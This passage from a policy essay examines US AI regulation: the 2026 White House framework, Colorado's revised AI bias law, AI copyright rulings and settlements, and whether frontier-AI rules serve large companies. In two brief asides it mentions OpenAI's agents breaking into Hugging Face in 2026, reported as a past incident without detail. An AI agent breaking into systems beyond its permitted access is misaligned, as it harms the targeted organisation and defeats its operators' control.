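The administration then asked Congress for a national law. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes recommendations in seven areas: children, communities, copyright, free speech, innovation, the workforce and the preemption of state laws. The recommendations include age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, protection from higher electricity bills near data centres, and action against scams that impersonate people. The framework also recommends that Congress not create a new federal body to regulate AI. None of the recommendations are binding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

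The framework's omission of algorithmic discrimination matters less if existing law already addresses it. The administration could fairly point out that the framework relies on existing regulators and would let states enforce their general consumer protection laws. But by then Trump had told federal agencies to give low priority to the part of existing law that best fits the problem.

Smith went further and argued that, under the framework, requiring a healthcare company to audit its software for bias would count as an "ideological agenda". That phrase comes from a passage about the government pressuring AI companies to change content. The framework doesn't propose such an audit, but it doesn't clearly rule one out either, because a hospital's risk score is not obviously content.

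### Colorado's law

There was no federal law on AI bias. The most ambitious state law was Colorado's, which covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care, education and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 despite "reservations", according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

The law never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reported that legislators moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged it in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. On 27 April a judge temporarily blocked enforcement, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a website about regulation. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which had passed the state senate by 34 to 1 and the house by 57 to 6.

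The two laws differ as follows, mostly according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*:

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that make an important decision or are a "substantial factor" in it | Those that "materially influence" one |
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and users must take reasonable care | No such duty |
| Risk management | Programmes to manage risk, and yearly impact assessments | Neither |
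| Liability | Joint, so one company can have to pay for another's fault | Divided according to each company's fault |
| Starting date | 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reported that companies must still disclose their use of these systems and keep records, and that the state attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. But disclosure would do little for a patient whom the hospital program ranked too low. She might learn that software had influenced the decision, but not that it favoured White patients, which shows up only when someone compares large groups. The yearly assessments would have given the hospital a reason to make that comparison.

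In late 2026 the replacement for the Colorado AI Act had still not taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay it further.

### The change of government

Both the timing of the federal losses and the reasons officials gave suggest that the change of president caused the losses. The protections lasted until January 2025 and then ended quickly. Federal civil rights offices were still meeting about AI in Biden's final months, and within about six months of taking office Trump had revoked Biden's order and issued his own on disparate impact and "woke AI". The officials' reasons reflected the new president's views. Sacks, complaining of "ideological meddling", objected to the state bias rules themselves and did not argue that Washington had more urgent AI risks to deal with.

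This explanation works less well for Colorado, where Governor Polis signed both laws and Democrats controlled the legislature throughout. The Justice Department's lawsuit added federal pressure, but Polis had doubts about the 2024 law before Trump returned to office.

### Industry opposition

If companies were responsible, we would expect them to have fought particular rules, and the rules that cost them most to have disappeared even where the same party stayed in power. Colorado fits this pattern well. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reported that many people in the technology industry had warned that the 2024 law would drive companies out of the state. One AI company sued. The replacement law removed the duty of care and the yearly assessments, which required the most work, and kept disclosure, which is cheaper.

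According to Taft, the new law came out of several years of negotiation that included groups seeking more regulation, so companies did not simply dictate the result. The lopsided votes suggest that many legislators who wanted consumer protection accepted the compromise, perhaps because a court had already blocked the original law.

The evidence that AI companies influenced policy is weaker in Washington. The framework's opposition to a new regulator suits them, and Smith thought it read mainly like "an industry growth strategy". But the administration already dislikes regulation, so it may have taken this position without companies persuading it.

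### Did catastrophic risk crowd bias out?

Federal agencies did more work on AI bias in 2023 and 2024, as warnings about extinction spread. If concern about catastrophic risk had displaced concern about bias, that work should have slowed. Biden covered both subjects in the same executive order. Trump revoked the rules on both together, though displacement should have left the rules on frontier models better off than those on bias. The March 2026 framework has only one item on frontier models, which asks that national security agencies have the expertise to understand them. In Colorado, the main objections to the state's AI bias law were about cost.

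A later event fits the critics' prediction better. In 2026, Trump set up a voluntary scheme for early access to powerful models but restored none of the protections against bias. This shows that his administration took the danger from powerful models seriously, but not the danger of bias. It is weak evidence that the first concern displaced the second, since officials had rejected the bias rules on principle more than a year earlier.

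The critics' case is strongest on Congress. Almost everything Biden's officials did about bias was guidance, enforcement or an executive order, which his successor could undo without Congress. A new law would have been much harder to reverse. In 2023 and 2024 Democrats held the White House and the Senate, and interest in AI was unusually high. Schumer's group spent months on forums and a roadmap that proposed no new law against discrimination, while Blumenthal worked on licensing. Even if catastrophic risk took only a modest share of senators' time, that time mattered because the opportunity ended with the 2024 election.

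It was a poor opportunity, though, because Republicans had controlled the House since January 2023 and any bill needed their support. Lawyers writing on JD Supra took the agencies' April 2023 statement as a tacit admission that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely soon. Congress had also failed to act before the warnings about extinction became prominent. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill that banned discriminatory uses of personal data and made large companies assess their algorithms, but the full House never voted on it.

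In June 2024 the sponsors of a privacy bill removed its civil rights section to try to win over Republican leaders in the House. Civil rights groups objected, the Republican leaders remained opposed, and the committee cancelled its vote. The episode would be much stronger evidence for the critics if the sponsors had cut protections against bias to save rules on frontier models.

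## What happened to copyright

People harmed by biased software usually need an agency to investigate for them, and federal agencies had little interest in doing so after January 2025. Copyright owners could sue without an agency's help, and they brought dozens of cases against AI companies.

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text, and have to copy the text to do it. American law gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to make copies, so a developer who copies a book without permission infringes unless an exception applies. The exception in these cases is fair use, which lets people copy for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Judges weigh four factors:

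1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work
2. the nature of the work, since novels get more protection than collections of facts
3. how much of the work the user copied
4. the effect on the market for the work.

### The four factors in one case

Judge William Alsup applied all four fair use factors in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Three authors had sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude, its chatbot. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites rather than buy them, to avoid what Dario Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept both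 collections in a permanent library and took books from it for training.

Alsup treated training, scanning and piracy as separate uses:

| Factor | Copies used for training | Purchased books, scanned | Pirated books kept in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
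| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

On training, Alsup found the purpose "quintessentially transformative", because Anthropic used the books to build a system that writes new text. The second factor weighed against Anthropic, which had chosen these books for their good writing. Anthropic had copied them whole, but Alsup thought this reasonable, since a model needs billions of words and Claude never showed users the authors' text. He assumed that the model had memorised the books almost word for word, but gave weight to the filters that kept the text from the public. The authors did not claim that any of it had reached users.

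The authors also argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright law does not protect authors from competition. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, objected in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that he had "glossed over" the most important fair use factor.

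Alsup ruled differently on the pirated library. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them, so it could not defend the whole collection as a step towards training. Each download also replaced a sale. Alsup ordered a trial on damages and said that buying a copy later would not excuse the theft.

### What one book was worth

Anthropic settled before the trial. In July 2026 another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the deal in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The company will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books:

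*$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,460 ≈ $3,109 per book*

The lawyers get $101.6 million of the settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), and running it will cost about $15 million, which reduces the payment to about $2,870 per book. But by April owners had claimed only 440,490 of the books. If the claimants share all the remaining money, each book earns about $3,140, before some smaller legal expenses. An author often has to split this with a publisher.

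The list is much shorter than the seven million downloads because it leaves out duplicates and any book whose owner had not registered the copyright in time. A jury could have awarded between $750 per book, the usual minimum, and $150,000 per book for deliberate infringement. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* put the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the maximum for the books on the final list was about $72 billion.

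The $3,109 is the price of settling a piracy claim, and is little guide to what a licence to train on a book would cost. On Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys a second-hand copy and scans it owes the author nothing. The settlement covers only past copying, so authors can still sue over anything Claude writes and over Anthropic's conduct after August 2025. Rights holders for 1,802 books opted out, and some have filed their own suits.

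Andrea Bartz, the novelist the case is named after, called the settlement "an important first step toward accountability". In a statement printed by The Indian Express, Anthropic stressed that the court had found training to be fair use. Both accounts were accurate, but each left out part of the case.

### A second judge disagrees

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for an AI company, but argued that AI companies should usually lose such cases. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but gave up after finding that individual authors usually held the rights and no organisation could license them collectively.

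Chhabria considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book:

- The model might reproduce the book. Llama would not produce more than 50 words from any of these, even when an expert tried to make it.
- The author might lose the fee for a training licence. Chhabria refused to count this, because every fair use deprives somebody of a fee they could have charged, so the argument is circular.
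- The model might fill the market with similar books, which he called market dilution. Agatha Christie's sales would survive this, he thought, but the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed.

He expected the third argument to win many future cases, and rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a model can quickly produce countless books. But the thirteen authors suing Meta had barely made the argument and offered no evidence for it, so he had to rule for Meta. He added that his decision bound only those authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, an entry in its index of cases, accurately gives the outcome as "Fair use found", but is easy to misread as a broader ruling.

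The judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria thought courts should judge a download by its eventual purpose, which was training. Alsup doubted that any later purpose could excuse a pirated download. If Chhabria's view had prevailed in *Bartz*, Anthropic might have had much less reason to pay.

Neither ruling binds other courts. Earlier in 2025, a Delaware judge had rejected a fair use defense in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where Ross had copied Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a competing search tool. Alsup distinguished that case because Ross's tool did not generate new text.

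### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other news publishers later joined it. Their case is stronger in two respects. They say that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced articles word for word, which the plaintiffs in *Bartz* never claimed about Claude. They also have evidence about the market, which the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked.

Some of that evidence comes from the defendants. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quoted unsealed messages in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period". Microsoft, also a defendant, found that people were 83% to 93% less likely to click through to the Times and the Daily News from its Copilot chatbot than from its search engine.

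The click figures are limited as evidence about training, because a chatbot can look up today's article and summarise it even if its developer never trained it on the newspaper. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued in a brief supporting neither side that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

Digiday also quoted David Buttle, who runs a licensing coalition for publishers and pointed out that OpenAI and Microsoft already pay some publishers for the same kind of content, so a market for it exists. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. The New York judge may count them, because the appeals court above him counted lost licence fees in *Texaco*, an older case about photocopied scientific articles.

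The court had not ruled on fair use by 2 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The publishers are claiming for 10.8 million works, which would come to about $34 billion at the *Bartz* price. However, the court does not have to use that price, and many of the works are short articles.

### What Congress and the administration did

The Copyright Office, which advises Congress, published an early version of its report on AI training in May 2025. The office concluded that training for research was likely to be fair use, but that copying vast numbers of works to make commercial products that compete with them was much less likely to be, especially if the developer had obtained the works illegally. It accepted the idea of market dilution a month before Chhabria did, but advised against new legislation for the time being, preferring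 to let licensing develop. The day after the report appeared, the Trump administration dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter. Many people suspected a connection because of the timing, though the timing does not prove one.

Several members of Congress wanted to go further. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed in 2024 requiring developers to tell the Copyright Office, before releasing a model, which copyrighted works they had used. The TRAIN Act, from the Vermont Democrat Peter Welch, would let copyright owners who suspect a company of using their work demand its training records. That would help owners, who can't easily sue over copying that only the company can see. The bill's sponsors included Marsha Blackburn, whose work on children's safety Public First later advertised. Neither proposal has become law.

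In its March 2026 framework, the White House said it believed training AI on copyrighted material was legal, acknowledged that others disagreed, and wanted the courts to settle the question. It suggested that Congress might let copyright owners bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, which would address the problem Meta ran into. But it also said Congress should not decide when a company needs a licence, and authors have little to bargain with if companies can use their books for free. The framework also recommended protecting people from unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness.

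The administration at first left the question to the courts, but on 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI against the New York Times. The brief argued that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026). The newspaper replied that the government was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies against the creators whose work they had taken.

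### The senators who proposed licensing

Hawley and Blumenthal were among the lawmakers who gave catastrophic risk the most attention, so if that attention pushes out present-day harms, the effect should be easiest to see in their work. They had proposed licensing for advanced AI in 2023. In July 2025, just after Hawley held a hearing on the mass copying of books, they introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that trained AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without clear consent. In September 2025 they introduced a bill requiring developers to submit their most powerful systems for government testing.

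Two of the senators most worried about dangerous AI also wrote one of the strictest copyright bills, and one of them, Blumenthal, had hosted a Horizon fellow in 2023. Their distrust of the large AI companies seems to have led them to take up both issues. Their example counts against the claim that a legislator who takes up one will neglect the other.

The senators' two proposals are weaker evidence against Venkatasubramanian's argument about a single chance to legislate. Sponsoring a bill takes little effort, neither proposal has become law, and the copyright bill came almost two years after the licensing plan. A critic could say that the senators used the best moment, in 2023, on the wrong subject. But the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* and the Times both sued that year, when warnings about extinction were most prominent, and judges have to decide the cases before them whatever the Senate is discussing.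 The lawsuits went ahead even if those warnings drew some public interest away from copyright, as one weak analysis of internet searches suggested.

### Why EA-linked organisations have mostly kept out

EA-linked organisations have played little visible part in any of this. Copyright was not among Alstott's six recommendations to the Senate or the main demands of the Center for AI Policy. None of the six briefs that outsiders filed in *Kadrey* came from an EA-linked group. CSET, RAND, CNAS and the Center for AI Safety are also not among the supporters whose briefs OpenAI quoted in the Times case. RAND did publish a paper on AI and copyright law in 2024, but it explained the law rather than campaigning to change it.

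The simplest explanation is that copyright was a low priority. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on AI governance excluded work without major relevance to catastrophic risk, and getting authors paid does not obviously have that relevance. It might if making companies pay for training data would slow them down. But Chhabria thought it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology, since firms expecting large profits would find a way to pay. If he is right, someone concerned only with extinction has little to gain from fighting over copyright.

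The venue also partly explains why EA-linked groups stayed out. Copyright disputes depend on old precedents and evidence about book sales, which AI safety researchers don't study. The Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR, which campaign on present-day harms, filed no brief in *Kadrey* either. Still, courts accept briefs from almost anyone with something to say. A library association, a venture capital firm and a comedian all supported OpenAI, so an EA-linked group that cared about the outcome could have taken part.

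The least flattering explanation for the silence is that some of the movement's largest donors have held stakes in Anthropic, and strict consent rules would cost the company a great deal. But a group protecting that investment would have had good reason to back the AI companies in court, as Khosla Ventures did for OpenAI. Several EA-linked groups also campaigned for licensing or testing, which would have burdened Anthropic. The conflict of interest is real, and it could have made silence more comfortable without causing it. The groups' absence from *Kadrey* doesn't show whether they were indifferent or compromised, since either kind of organisation would have stayed out.

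## Whether rules on advanced AI serve the largest companies

Critics think that rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe may help the largest companies in two ways. While lawmakers discuss future models, the companies can keep selling current ones with few restrictions. Fear of catastrophe can also justify rules so expensive to follow that smaller rivals can't comply. Either would be a form of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

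### Raji and Levine on licensing

Raji objected that licensing would hurt the largest companies' rivals. "There will only be a subset of companies positioned to accommodate a licensing regime," she told Politico in 2023. Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules on frontier models would burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He said start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because they build less dangerous systems and would not have to follow the rules.

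Some invented figures show where each of them is right. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in testing, paperwork and legal advice, whatever its size. Then

*burden = compliance cost ÷ annual revenue*

| Developer | Annual revenue | Burden if the law covers everyone | Burden if it exempts revenue below $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| Challenger | $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
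| Large | $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without an exemption, the small developer's burden is 500 times the large one's. The $500 million threshold comes from SB 53, a 2025 California law, as described in eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. With the exemption, the small developer pays nothing, as Levine said, but the advantage he promised is tiny because the large one loses only 0.05% of its revenue.

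The challenger still pays a share of revenue nearly 17 times as high as the large company's, but 0.83% is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. A licence requirement could, because the challenger would have to wait for approval. If the challenger spends $30 million a month and a regulator takes six months to approve its first frontier model, the challenger spends $180 million, or 30% of a year's revenue, while it waits. The large company also has to wait for approval of its next model, but it can sell its already approved frontier model in the meantime.

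Levine was therefore right about developers that stay well below the frontier, and Raji had a good point about those that want to reach it. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) raised the same concern as Raji, calling licensing "impractical and anti-competitive", but still recommended a dedicated regulator to set and enforce standards.

The choice of threshold also affects which companies a rule covers. A revenue test exempts a heavily funded laboratory that has sold very little, however dangerous its model. New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. That test would cover the laboratory, but it doesn't exempt a developer that has spent most of its money on training.

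### The companies on licensing

Altman's request for licensing could reflect sincere concern or a wish to limit competition. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded him telling a Senate panel in May 2023 that the government might license and test models above a threshold. He said computing power would be the easiest measure, but he preferred to use capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He didn't want to slow down start-ups, researchers or open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. Levine described the same exemption several months later. But when Senator Booker asked about the concentration of power, Altman said that having few companies at the leading edge had benefits as well as dangers, since there would be fewer to watch.

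By contrast, IBM's Christina Montgomery told the same panel that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and should require companies to assess high-risk uses, including by testing for bias. Her plan would have covered a biased hiring tool, which a licence for frontier models would not cover.

A month later, Clark worried that licensing meant picking winners, a concern close to Raji's. Anthropic was then two years old and much smaller than Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, so it may have feared that the government would pick another company.

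In 2024 IBM and Meta led a loosely coordinated campaign in Washington against strict AI rules. Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, some start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch joined them. They argued that AI was more of a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that such rules would give China the lead. Representative Lieu, who had earlier said he was "freaked out" by frontier models, told Politico he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. Obernolte called licensing "the wrong path". After the Hugging Face break-in two years later, both men introduced bills on dangerous AI.

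Meta and IBM had many existing products to protect, but they campaigned to persuade Congress that catastrophe was unlikely. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of catastrophe protects existing products.

It does fit a narrower version of the capture argument, made in The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape*, that some companies want regulation to hold back open-source competitors. OpenAI keeps its leading models on its own servers and can switch them off. A developer that has published a model can't switch off copies that others have downloaded, so it might be unable to meet a shutdown requirement, even if it is as rich as Meta. The revenue figures in the table above don't account for this kind of burden.

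OpenAI also stopped pressing for licences. When Altman testified before the Senate again in May 2025, he urged a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a notable shift. If he had wanted licensing mainly to keep out rivals, he gave up on it quickly, though he may have judged that the Trump administration would never agree to it. TIME (2024) had already reported that companies that sounded cooperative in public tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings.

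### Three state bills

State bills are a better test than speeches because companies had to respond to specific text. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop. It would have required safety tests and a way to shut a model down, according to Telecom Live's *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*. It would also have required outside audits and made companies liable for some harms.

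SB 53, which replaced SB 1047 a year later, dropped both the audits and the liability, as *The U.S.'s biggest state by population and economy* noted. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar.

The companies' positions, mostly from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), were:

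| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it before it passed | Supported the signed version |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position at first, later support | Supported the signed version |
| Google | Opposed | A trade group representing it opposed | A trade group with ties to it opposed |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it "a positive step" once signed | Opposed through affiliated groups |
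| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No public position | No public position |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict rules, but most of the positions it lists are easy to check. It lists Meta as having no public position on SB 53, while KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quoted the company praising the law.

Most of the leading AI companies did not act as if SB 1047 would protect them from competition. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* argues that OpenAI's opposition discredits the claim that the bill would have given it a lasting monopoly. The opposition does suggest that OpenAI didn't expect one. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), opponents said that compliance costs could cripple start-ups. Few start-ups can spend $100 million on a model, but some build their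 products on open models that a large developer might have stopped publishing under the bill.

OpenAI's (2024) letter opposing the bill also counts against the idea that companies use warnings of catastrophe to delay rules on present products. OpenAI told Wiener that Washington should handle risks such as biological weapons, and suggested that states deal with "potential bias in hiring, deepfakes" instead. That is nearly the opposite of what a company trying to delay those rules would propose. But the suggestion would have cost OpenAI little, since employers and the firms that sell them hiring software would bear much of the cost of a law on biased hiring.

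Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is mixed. According to The Nation (2024), it pressed lawmakers in July 2024 to allow enforcement only after harm had occurred, which disappointed safety groups. Lawmakers accepted many of its changes, and Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill more firmly. Those from OpenAI, Google and Meta were contradicting their current or former employers, so their fears are poor evidence of a corporate plan.

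Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. A California State Assembly analysis listed two industry groups against the bill and three more that opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Wiener's office, in a California State Senate press release, said the bill turned the leading companies' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". But Anthropic may have given up little by endorsing it, since a company that already keeps such commitments loses almost nothing when its competitors have to keep them too.

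OpenAI asked California for an easier way to comply with state rules. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, urged Newsom to treat developers as complying if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code. Lehane also wanted California to exempt smaller developers, so the proposal was probably not an attempt to burden them.

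In New York the industry got much of what it wanted. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53, which California had changed at the request of powerful developers. Legislators won back a few stronger provisions. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that a group of technology companies and universities spent perhaps $17,000 to $25,000 on ads against the bill, and that the ads may have reached more than two million people. Tech:NYC, one of the groups through which Meta had opposed the bill, welcomed the final law.

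The RAISE Act's fines for failing to report or making false statements can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Global Relay. The large developer in the table above earns $1 million in less than an hour.

These cases contain much better evidence that companies weakened rules than that they used rules to keep out competitors. Weakening a rule can also be regulatory capture, but it fails the people the rule was supposed to protect and leaves small developers no worse off.

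### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Clark published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks responded on X by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei repeated that the company wanted a national standard.

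SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a month earlier, is a poor example of what Sacks described, because its main duties don't apply to start-ups. His point is stronger for state laws in general, because Anthropic had opposed federal attempts to override them earlier in 2025, and an override would have removed rules that do apply to small firms. But a company trying to capture a regulator would be unlikely to defend the power of 50 legislatures to write different rules, all of which it would have to obey. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists profit when start-ups face fewer rules.

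### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI resumed asking for binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for national requirements on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He said they should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", not to start-ups or researchers far from the frontier, and should not entrench incumbents. He named no federal bill that OpenAI would support.

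He did endorse four California bills:

- SB 813, which lets the state accredit independent organisations to assess AI
- AB 1405, which makes AI auditors register and meet standards of independence
- SB 1119, which protects children who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, which requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen for biological threats.

The legislature had already passed all four bills. Newsom signed the two auditing bills the same day and SB 1119 the next, so OpenAI's endorsement could have done little to get them enacted. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them, and said it had changed its position because of recent advances in AI. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has reason to look responsible.

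The auditing laws don't require any developer to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that if someone sues over harm done by a model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A rich company can afford that evidence more easily than a small one, so fixed costs still put small companies at a disadvantage, even though the law imposes none. But auditors must not assess their own earlier work or have financial ties that would compromise their judgement, which makes it harder for a company to buy a favourable report.

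SB 1119, by contrast, covers products already on sale and requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. OpenAI's support for it is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep lawmakers focused on the future, though Lehane said the bill built on protections OpenAI had already introduced.

At the end of September, leading AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favoured self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Lehane had written that voluntary standards should complement mandatory ones, so a company could consistently support both. However, if Congress adopts only voluntary standards, the companies will have been praised for requesting mandatory rules without having to follow them.

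### How to tell capture from good faith

A company may support a rule because it believes the danger is real, because the rule will cost its competitors more, because it fears a stricter one, or because it wants good publicity. Any of these motives, or several at once, can lead to the same endorsement. Opposition is just as hard to interpret, so Meta's resistance to SB 1047 doesn't prove that the bill would have made anyone safer.

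The text of a law is better evidence of whether it serves the largest companies than the list of its supporters. An incumbent seeking protection from competitors would be unlikely to want a rule that exempts small developers, gives challengers a quick decision on published criteria and requires more than the leading companies already do. Independent testing and fines that grow with revenue also make a law less useful to the companies it covers. Suspicion is more reasonable if a regulator can delay newcomers indefinitely, or if existing models are exempt from the tests that new ones must pass.

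Whoever writes the detailed standards can tilt them. Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS replied in effect that governments know too little to write good rules without the companies. Officials could use the companies' knowledge and still publish every draft and suggestion, which would let outsiders see who had asked for what. Nobody outside government could see this for RAND's contribution to Biden's order.

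The clause on other laws affects present-day harms most directly. A federal bill could require real tests of frontier models and, in exchange, cancel state rules on biased decisions or shield developers from lawsuits. The largest companies could easily afford the tests, and they would escape rules on the products they already sell. If the bill left those state rules and lawsuits alone, its sponsors could accept the companies' support as sincere without conceding anything in return.

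## Where the two sets of concerns compete and where they combine

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a trade of this kind. Their draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would set federal rules on frontier models in return for preempting (overriding) state laws. Congress had passed very little on AI, while states enacted 131 AI bills in 2025 alone, according to a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A federal law could therefore satisfy people worried about catastrophe while removing protections that other people now have under state law.

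### Preemption with nothing in return

A clause in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, without setting any federal rules. Its supporters cut the period to five years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

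Both groups had reason to fight the clause, because it threatened Colorado's discrimination law as well as the frontier bills in California and New York. Leicht traces the current alliance to that fight and says it includes people who in 2016 might have had floor seats at the Democratic convention and others who might have sat on Breitbart's editorial board. With a margin of 99 to 1, neither group's support can have been decisive.

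Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge those laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with AI laws deemed "onerous". Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

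The Justice Department later joined the lawsuit against Colorado's discrimination law, and the administration also opposed frontier rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had written a bill that would have required safety plans from the largest developers and child protection plans for popular chatbots. The White House called it "unfixable" in February 2026, and it died in the state senate after clearing a house committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

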